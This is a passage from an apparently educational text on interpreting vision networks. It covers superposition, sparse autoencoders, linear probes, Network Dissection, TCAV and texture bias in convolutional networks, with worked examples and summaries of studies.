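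### Three features in two units

InceptionV1 has a unit in layer 4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than refining it into a better car detector. They suggested that this saves units for other purposes and does little harm, because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. They called this superposition. The general hypothesis is that a layer stores more learned features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

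Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really do this. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of activations h, and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and we can call the results readouts. With three equally important features and two units, the best arrangement for rare features is a triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

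(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither unit represents a single feature. The first unit's activation is 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when either of the others is. With b = 0, the readouts are:

| Features present | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First, and second at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
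| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the overlap produces two false readouts of −0.5. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are present, each feature's readout drops by half the other's strength, so a strong feature can reduce a weak one's readout to zero. When all three are present, they cancel completely.

Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rare. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, always at strength 1 and independently of the others. Two features occur together with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared errors then add up to 0.5. All three occur with probability p³, with a total error of 3. The triangle's average error is

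0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two of the features their own units and always guess p for the third, which has an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. If each is present one time in a hundred, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller than the alternative's.

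The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behave this way. When features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and later arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that always did tended to be perpendicular, where they can't interfere. That fits the mixture of cars and dogs in InceptionV1. (*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) connects this interference with networks' vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in their input.)

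Real layers have hundreds of units, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out how wide the layer in this model must be to represent every feature. If there are n features and k of them are present on average, the width must grow roughly in proportion to k log(n/k). By this formula, if there are 10,000 features and 50 are present on average, doubling the total number of features requires only about 13 per cent more units, but doubling the number present at once requires about 74 per cent more. In narrower layers, the network dropped some features altogether, even though all were equally common and equally important.

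In these models, the researchers choose the features and can check how the network stores them. Nobody has a list of the features in InceptionV1, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition does occur in a real layer, the features are directions that we have to find from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the list of activations a from one layer (in a convolutional network, the activations of all units at one position), turns it into a longer list of components z, and rebuilds a from z:

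z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of D is the direction of one component. Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second is the LASSO's penalty, which sets most entries of z to zero. The LASSO selects from input variables that have already been measured, whereas the autoencoder also has to learn its variables. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of D, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer, without changing the reconstruction. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

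The components are meant to match the features, but minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that they will. In the triangle example, when the second and third features are both present at strength 1, the activations are (−1, 0). An autoencoder with three correct components needs two of them to rebuild this, at a penalty of 2λ. If it has a fourth component, that one can point at (−1, 0), which reduces the penalty to λ. The loss is lower, but the new component represents a combination of two features instead of a single feature.

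*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature composition and lists two other common failures. In feature splitting, one concept is split across several components. In feature absorption, a general component stops responding in certain cases because a more specialised component responds instead. For example, a component for birds might not respond to penguins.

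### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of the network, with two to eight times as many components as units. Many of the components were easier to interpret than the units they came from. Earlier attempts to classify one unit in the second layer had failed, but the autoencoder split it into components for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. A unit in layer 3b that responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side, contributed to two components, one for boundaries in general and one for the edges of fur.

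The curve detectors provide a better test, because researchers already knew part of the answer. Gorton tested the autoencoder on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used to study the original units. Some components closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations between those the known units covered. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the drawings don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a photograph shows.

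Some units in layer 3b respond to curves at two very different angles. For one of these, 3b:359, the autoencoder found a component for each angle and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with successively larger values of the penalty λ. With each increase, the strongest response of the two-angle component shrank and those of the single-angle components grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the components found depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

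Gorton presents these results as examples. She expects them to be typical but does not try to show this systematically. She also trained the autoencoders for the last two layers on only some of each layer's units. InceptionV1 divides these layers into branches with kernels of different sizes, and Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across several branches. This doesn't invalidate the components she found, but she must have missed others.

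### Do the usual scores measure interpretability?

Looking at examples is slow, so researchers usually judge an autoencoder by automatic scores. Most recent work on these scores uses transformers, and the results may not hold for convolutional networks. Each unit in InceptionV1 has its own ReLU, which makes features more likely to line up with single units. Elhage and colleagues explain that the main activations of a transformer have no such preferred directions.

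Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared seven scores for 27 autoencoders, all trained on vision transformers. Six of the scores were standard. The seventh measures how well an explanation of a component in words predicts its activations, a test researchers already use for single units. A program describes each square of a 4-by-4 grid over each image. A language model then explains the component using the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activate it. The model uses this explanation to predict activations for ten other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

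Every autoencoder rebuilt the activations well, accounting for 89 to 99 per cent of their variance. The explanation scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and the autoencoder with the lowest score still accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. Only three pairs of scores had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. For example, autoencoders with fewer active components had directions that overlapped more. The explanation score did not correlate strongly with any other score. Neither did the monosemanticity score, which also aims to capture interpretability, by measuring how similar the images that activate a component are.

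To check the explanation score, the researchers asked people to do the language model's task. Across 14 images, people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and the survey covered only two components, for branches and water. The score also depends on the written descriptions, so a component for a texture that is hard to describe could score low even if the texture is easy to recognise.

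Many of the autoencoders were not very sparse, either. In nine of them, about half of all components were active at a time, and in another nine, about a fifth were. In the remaining nine, fewer than 1 per cent were active, and these autoencoders had the highest average explanation score, 0.35 compared with 0.26 and 0.08 for the other two groups. The study is convincing evidence that good reconstruction doesn't make components interpretable, but weaker evidence about how interpretable a well-trained vision autoencoder can be.

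### Labelled birds and random components

Klotz and colleagues compared components against labels that people had already given to photographs. One of the photograph collections they used has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped belly or a spotted breast. For each attribute, they looked for up to three components that together were active on the photographs with that label and inactive on the rest.

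A good match could still be misleading. If most birds with spotted breasts were thrushes, a component that responds to some other property of thrushes would also match the label. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute, such as the same bird with and without a spotted breast. The matched components should respond to the picture with the attribute and not to the other.

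Trained autoencoders did clearly better on both tests than an untrained autoencoder or random activations, whose scores on the edited pictures fell almost to zero. But the monosemanticity score barely differed between trained autoencoders and random ones. Another popular measure, of how well similar images stay similar after encoding, was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

Tests with the edited pictures also showed a problem with large autoencoders. As TopK autoencoders grew to 2,048 components, their matches with the bird labels kept improving, but the response to the edits peaked with far fewer components and then fell sharply. With more components, it is easier to find one that matches a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. These results also come from the transformers CLIP and DINOv2.

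An untrained autoencoder is an easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested harder baselines on language models. In one version, they fixed the components' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder and trained the directions. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had found real features, these versions should have scored much worse than fully trained ones.

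| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a labelled concept from a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit in the third version is looser than it sounds. It allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has almost no similarity to any given feature, but a turn of that size can raise the similarity to about 0.6. Some of these "random" components may therefore have learned a good deal. The scores are still flawed, because they fail to distinguish these partly trained components from fully trained ones.

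Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs rebuilt about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real networks, TopK found 43 per cent and the other designs found 7 to 9 per cent. All four found the most common features and missed the rare ones.

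Random components can also serve as a statistical control. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took 512 active components from a small language model and gave each an artificial counterpart with the same correlations to the other components but no information about the outcome. A regression then used both sets to predict whether film reviews were positive. Of the real components, 129 beat their counterparts by enough to count as discoveries, under a rule meant to keep false discoveries to about 10 per cent of the total.

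Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, because a component may really detect dates and still be of no use for judging a film review. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a suppressor variable, such as x₂ in the model x₁ − x₂, would easily beat its twin.

### Different components from the same activations

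Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, with about 131,000 components, only 30 per cent appeared in both autoencoders. TopK was less stable than the older design with the penalty λ, although it had recovered far more of the artificial features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

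The ten LASSO models of house prices disagreed in a similar way, but some of that disagreement arose because each model was fitted to different homes, whereas these autoencoders were trained on identical data. The regressions also had a fixed list of variables with agreed meanings, so it was easy to see that one model used the number of rooms and another the floor area. Two autoencoders may have no components in common.

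Part of the disagreement may be harmless. As with the coefficients of two nearly identical inputs, the data may determine a group of directions well but not the individual ones. If a group of activations fills a plane evenly, any two perpendicular components in that plane describe it equally well, so different starting weights will lead to different pairs that span the same plane.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation. For each component, they estimated how likely a similar one was to appear in a newly trained autoencoder. Most of the autoencoder's ability to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable components. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial cues, but they reflected groups of directions that did reappear.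 In artificial data, autoencoders with different starting weights learned the right group but different directions within it.

This is a good reply to the charge that autoencoders find nothing real. It is less helpful to someone who wants to name each component and trace a circuit through it, as researchers did with the curve units, because the names of the unstable components would change with every training run. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the components as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses. A researcher who accepts this can still ask whether a particular component has the effect its label implies.

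### Testing components by intervention

Photographs that strongly activate a component can suggest the wrong label, for the same reason they can with a unit. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that relying on them may fail when a component doesn't correspond to one place in the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Stevens and colleagues want controlled interventions as well as photographs.

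Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied components in models that combine a vision transformer and a language model. They gave the model a blank white image, added one component's direction to the activations at every position, and asked the model to describe the image. Because the image was blank, the description could not come from image content that happened to appear alongside the component. Adding random directions instead produced much worse descriptions.

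In one case, the language model had looked at the photographs for a component and described a bird on a branch among blossoms. With the white image, it described a dense tangle of thin branches with small, dark berries. The birds in the photographs had apparently misled it. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 components for which the two methods differed most. When the photographs had an overlay to show where the component was active, the method based on photographs described a background as an animal in 125 cases. The white image never led to this mistake. (This is not an overall error rate, since they picked the components for disagreement.)

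But the white image did not give better explanations overall. The researchers tested each explanation by generating new pictures from it and checking whether these activated the component more than random photographs did. For one model, the generated pictures did so 68 per cent of the time with explanations from the white image and 79 per cent with explanations from photographs. Combining the two methods, by adding the direction while the model processed the photographs, raised this to 84 per cent.

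Interventions are also possible in convolutional networks. *SALVE* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, and edits the autoencoder's components to control what the network does. It uses activations from the end of the network, after averaging over all positions, so it can't show how the network assembles a component from earlier ones. A natural next experiment would be to remove one of Gorton's new curve components from InceptionV1 and see whether the later units for circles and spirals respond less to curves at that angle.

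Klotz and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier for each labelled attribute, directly on the original activations. These classifiers matched the labels much better than any autoencoder's components did, so even the better autoencoders are not the best way to find a concept that somebody can already name. Autoencoders might still find features that nobody thought to label, such as the missing curves.

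## Linear probes inside a network: testing for a named concept

To test for a named concept, such as "dog" or "striped", in a network's activations, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts a labelled property from the activations. Most probes are linear regressions or linear classifiers whose input variables are the activations of units, so their weights are as hard to interpret as the coefficients of any other linear model.

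An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses this information to classify images. Researchers have often confused the two claims.

### Comparing a unit with a labelled region

The simplest test doesn't require fitting a model. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, covering objects, object parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The labels for some of these categories, including objects and colours, mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

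For each unit, the researchers found the level of activation that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection. The places above this level form the unit's mask M, which they scaled up to the size of the photograph. They then compared M with the region L that carries a certain label:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union. The top counts the pixels that are in both regions, the bottom counts those in at least one, and the sums run over many photographs. Here is a "photograph" with only eight positions and a dog in the first four:

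```
position     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
dog label    1  1  1  1  0  0  0  0
fur unit     0  1  1  1  0  1  0  0
head unit    1  0  0  0  0  0  0  0
rug unit     0  0  0  0  0  1  1  0
```

The fur unit's mask and the dog overlap at three positions and together cover five, so the unit's IoU is 0.6. The head unit scores 0.25 and the rug unit scores 0.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, and gave it the label with the highest score. This threshold is low, since a mask and a labelled region of the same size need to overlap by only about 8 per cent. But for some concepts no unit can reach it, because a mask covers only 0.5 per cent of all positions. For a colour that fills a fifth of all pixels, the IoU is at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if the unit responds to nothing else. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the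 ranking of the networks.

The researchers had people check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People found a valid description for 194 of the 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer. They accepted the automatic label for 71 per cent of these 194 units, compared with 91 per cent for descriptions written by people. So people agreed with the automatic label for about 138 units, a little over half of the layer. In the first layer, they agreed with the label for only about 21 of 96 units.

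### Rotating the units

Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, labeling individual units would be pointless. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the fifth layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random combinations of those units at right angles to one another.

Suppose one unit responds to cats and another to cars. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into 0.71 × cat + 0.71 × car and 0.71 × car − 0.71 × cat. The first combination responds to both cats and cars, so it matches neither label well. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could reverse it with suitable weights.

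A full random rotation of the activations reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, also reports how rotation affected accuracy. A scene classifier reached 51.9 per cent accuracy when its top layers were retrained on the original activations and 51.7 per cent when they were retrained on the rotated ones.

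The units of this network are therefore special directions, although the task does not require them to be. This fits the explanation that each unit's own ReLU encourages features to line up with single units. Adding batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, left accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the number of matched concepts. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the layer.

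### Weighted combinations of units

The rotation test shows that random combinations are worse than single units, but a well-chosen combination could still be better. In the eight-position photograph, adding the fur and head masks and subtracting the rug mask gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1 and 0. The positive values are exactly at the dog's positions, so the IoU rises from 0.6 to 1.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, fitted such combinations to the Broden labels. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit and computed

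M(x; w) = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ is the activation of unit k at a position, Tₖ is the same 0.5 per cent threshold, and the bracket is 1 if Aₖ exceeds Tₖ and 0 otherwise. The function σ is S-shaped, and a position belongs to the predicted region if the output of σ is above one half. For concepts that only had to appear somewhere in the image, they used average activations instead of masks.

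On photographs not used for fitting, the combinations usually performed better than the best single unit. In marking where a concept appeared, they matched or beat that unit for 92 per cent of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 76 per cent in its fifth. In deciding whether a concept was present, they did so for 85 to 90 per cent of concepts in every layer. Performance improved about two- to fourfold in networks trained with class labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them, such as those trained to track moving objects.

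Part of the gain in marking regions probably comes from the thresholds. In many photographs of a dog, the best single unit never exceeded its threshold, so its overlap was zero. A combination can join the small masks of many units to cover a larger area. That may be why colours, which fill large areas, needed about 128 units before performance levelled off, while objects needed only 16. The presence test is the fairer comparison because it has no thresholds.

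In the fifth layer, a single unit beat the combination on the presence test for 133 concepts. Of these, 103 had at most 20 training photographs, so the probe, which had 256 weights to fit, learned chance patterns in those photographs.

Individual units also helped represent many concepts, which a list giving each unit one label does not show. For example, one unit in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and was useful for all three.

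### Stripes and zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further and asked whether a concept affects the network's output. Their method needs only example pictures, so a user can test a concept that was never among the network's classes. To test whether stripes matter for zebras:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
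2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Scale its list of weights to length 1. The result, v, is the concept activation vector.
5. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v.

The last quantity is the sensitivity S, which equals the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, multiplied by v:

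S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Take a layer with two units and let v = (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs might give:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
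|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on their signs, so a sensitivity of 0.001 would count as much as one of 1.4. A score near 1 can therefore mean a consistent but tiny effect.

A classifier will also produce a direction if the "concept" is a set of random pictures, and that direction may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time. They keep a result only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In InceptionV1, this control removed a misleading result in layer 4a, where "dotted" had scored high for zebras. Among the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

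Results from this method also support the interpretation of Google's synthesised dumbbells. Using only 30 pictures per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tested did.

The TCAV paper's strongest evidence comes from an experiment where the researchers knew roughly what the networks relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The networks differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. The researchers then removed the captions from the test pictures. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the picture. All four networks did so for cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable.

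Heatmaps did much worse at conveying the same information. Fifty people looked at heatmaps for two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Information that the network ignores

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to fur (a₁) and one that responds to a timestamp in the corner of the photograph (a₂). If the cat score is 2a₁ + 0a₂, a probe on the second unit can detect timestamps perfectly, even though they don't affect the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives leftovers from earlier processing as an example of such unused information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise treats probing as a measure of what information is available, and notes that language models' activations contain much more than their next-word predictions.

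This objection applies to Network Dissection and Net2Vec, which do not examine the rest of the network. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) describes research like Net2Vec as characterising correlations between a model's inputs and its internal representation.

Using a simple probe solves only part of the problem. If the signs of two units together determine a property, a small neural network used as a probe could learn to combine them, even if the original network never does. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, gives this as one reason researchers prefer linear probes, which many believe reveal features the network does use. But a linear probe can also detect information the network ignores, as the timestamp probe does.

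The sensitivity S addresses the objection. In the timestamp example, the gradient is (2, 0) and the probe's direction is (0, 1), so S is zero. But a gradient describes only very small changes, and moving along v may produce activations that no photograph would. Removing captions from real pictures is a better test, because we change the network's input and measure the result.

Researchers can also subtract the part of the activations that lies along v, replacing a with a − (a · v)v, and see whether the predictions change. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) combines probes with interventions on models that process both images and text. It tests whether the learned directions affect the output and, separately, whether they reflect the concept rather than statistical quirks of the data. Both tests are necessary. If the direction for "horse"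 also contains "grass", removing it might change the predictions only because it removes grass.

### What the probe may have learned instead

A probe for horses could be accurate because it detects saddles, fences or fields. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how common this is. They used ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, and 148 kinds of object from Broden.

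For each object, they trained a probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then ran it on more photographs without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly marked as positive. They trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 mistakes from other photographs without the object, so the second horse probe, for example, was trained without any photographs of horses.

On new photographs, half of which contained the object, the first probes were right 81 per cent of the time and the second probes 74 per cent. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first probes' accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object.

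The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the second probe's training photographs were chosen using the first. Photographs that score high along a direction will differ from other photographs along that direction, whatever they contain. Some of the second probe's ability to detect horses can therefore come from that selection. The experiment does show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its direction. The two probes' directions have a similarity of 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees, yet their accuracies differ by only seven percentage points. The first probes also had far more activations than training photographs and separated their training examples perfectly for all 148 objects, so many other directions would have fitted equally well.

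Net2Vec shows that probes can learn weights that point in similar directions for concepts that occur together. For the presence test, the closest direction to "bedroom" was "headboard", with a similarity of 0.90, followed by "bed" and "pillow". The closest to "dog" were "muzzle" and "paw". When the probes had to mark the exact region, the closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse". A photograph of a dog nearly always contains a muzzle, so separating the two requires a label for each pixel rather than one for the whole photograph.

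Repeating the training with other random pictures, as Kim and colleagues do, doesn't stop the classifier from relying on something else the concept pictures share. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, grass will help the classifier in all 500 runs. Varying the concept while keeping everything else the same avoids this problem, and Klotz and colleagues did so with edited pictures of birds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking where in the image a probe responds, much as Network Dissection does for units, and whether the probe still works when the image is altered. They found that probes matched the intended concept better if they ignored the object's position or were trained to take it into account.

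*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of language models, similarly calls a successful linear probe necessary but not sufficient evidence for a concept. If the labels correlate with style, the probe can detect style instead of the concept.

### Weights that only cancel noise

Even with perfectly chosen pictures, the classifier's weights can point in the wrong direction. Let two units have activations

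a₁ = t + d  and  a₂ = d

where t is 1 if the picture has stripes and 0 otherwise, and d is unrelated variation. This is the two-variable model again. The classifier separates the pictures with a₁ − a₂, so its direction is (0.71, −0.71), although stripes affect only the first unit.

Now suppose a class score depends only on the second unit, so its gradient is (0, 1). Stripes don't change this score. But the concept activation vector gives a sensitivity of −0.71 for every picture and a TCAV score of 0, which would wrongly imply that stripes always count against the class. The 500 repetitions would produce the same error, because every classifier needs the negative weight to cancel d.

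Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replace the classifier's weights with a pattern. For a label that is either present or absent, the pattern reduces to a difference of averages:

h = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

In the example, the pattern is (1, 0), and the sensitivity is correctly 0. The pattern also remains sensible when the units have different scales. If we multiply the first unit's activations by 1,000, the effect of stripes on that unit and the unit's entry in the pattern both grow by a factor of 1,000, while its weight in an unpenalised classifier shrinks by the same factor.

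Pahde and colleagues tested this on real networks. To find a concept's true direction, they made pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and measured how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on three sets of images, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were. The classifier was better at telling images with the concept from images without it, which is what it is trained to do.

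They also used the directions to repair networks. They added timestamps to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, so networks learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp direction. The table shows accuracy on test images that all have a timestamp.

| Network | No repair | Repair with classifier weights | Repair with pattern |
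|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 54% | 61% |

On images without timestamps, the repair with the pattern lowered VGG-16's accuracy only from 82 to 80 per cent, but ResNet-18's fell from 84 to 76. The benefit was much smaller for plasters, a flaw already present in some of the original skin photographs. With plasters pasted onto all the test images, VGG-16 scored 75 per cent without repair, 78 per cent with classifier weights and 79 per cent with the pattern. EfficientNet-B0 got slightly worse with the pattern. Pahde and colleagues point out that the plasters had little effect on two of the networks even before repair, and that pasting them in automatically is error-prone.

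So the correction matters most when a network depends heavily on the concept and the user needs its exact direction. Pahde and colleagues still recommend the classifier when the user only needs to detect whether a concept is present.

The pattern doesn't remove the problem of correlated concepts. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when a picture contains grass and 0 otherwise, and grass appears in 80 per cent of the striped pictures but only 30 per cent of the others. The difference of averages for this unit is 0.5, although the unit does not respond to stripes.

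*Beyond Decodability* (2026) suggests a way to deal with this. It proposes probes for language models that predict the activations from the properties, instead of the properties from the activations. Neuroscientists already do this with brain recordings. A pattern is the simplest such model, with only one property, but a regression can include several. With both stripes and grass as inputs, the coefficients for the unit in the example are 0 for stripes and 1 for grass. As with any omitted variable, the grass can be included only if somebody has labelled it.

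### Choosing the labels

The choice of comparison pictures also changes what a probe measures. Suppose the first unit responds to any strong texture and the second to parallel lines, with average activations of (3, 2) for striped pictures, (3, 0) for dotted ones and (0, 0) for random ones. The difference between striped and random pictures is (3, 2), which mostly reflects texture in general. The difference between striped and dotted pictures is (0, 2), which reflects only parallel lines. Kim and colleagues used this second kind of comparison for many of their results, with dots and mesh as the alternatives to stripes, so their finding about zebras is partly about how stripes differ from other textures.

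*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a different method to remove what all the objects have in common. It computes the average activation for each combination, such as "red square" or "blue triangle", and removes the part that lies along the average of all activations. It compares the resulting directions with those of trained classifiers.

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its dataset, Broden. In AlexNet, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows. The first unit may well respond to crosswalks, but it could equally respond to blinds or shelves. If a unit responds to something Broden has no label for, it gets either a low score or the closest available label.

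Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also see a risk of confirmation bias. When researchers find directions without labels, as with sparse autoencoders, they have to examine each one closely to work out what it means. A probe for "horse" already has a name, and researchers rarely check whether that name is accurate.

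## Texture, shape and invisible patterns: learned features people do not expect

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has labelled. A network may also rely on properties of an image that nobody would think to label, or that nobody can see. Researchers can look for these properties by altering images and recording how the network's outputs change.

### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional networks could still classify images after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. These results conflicted with many researchers' belief that the networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, and recognise objects by those shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks on images whose shape and texture came from different objects.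 They made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, using style transfer, an optimisation method that keeps the outlines of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another. For an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent.

People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks classified the images into the same 16 categories, and all four had correctly classified every object and texture when each was shown on its own.

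| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that their own ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture category for 48.4 per cent. Its shape share is therefore 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent, but 40 per cent of its answers matched neither cue.

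Geirhos and colleagues then gave every training image the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape share of 81 per cent, up from 22 per cent after ordinary training. Networks that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels were also trained and tested on each kind of image. The right class was among their top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs, but only 10 per cent of stylised ones. This suggests that ordinary training puts little pressure on networks to learn whole shapes, because tiny patches are enough for most photographs.

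### How much depends on training

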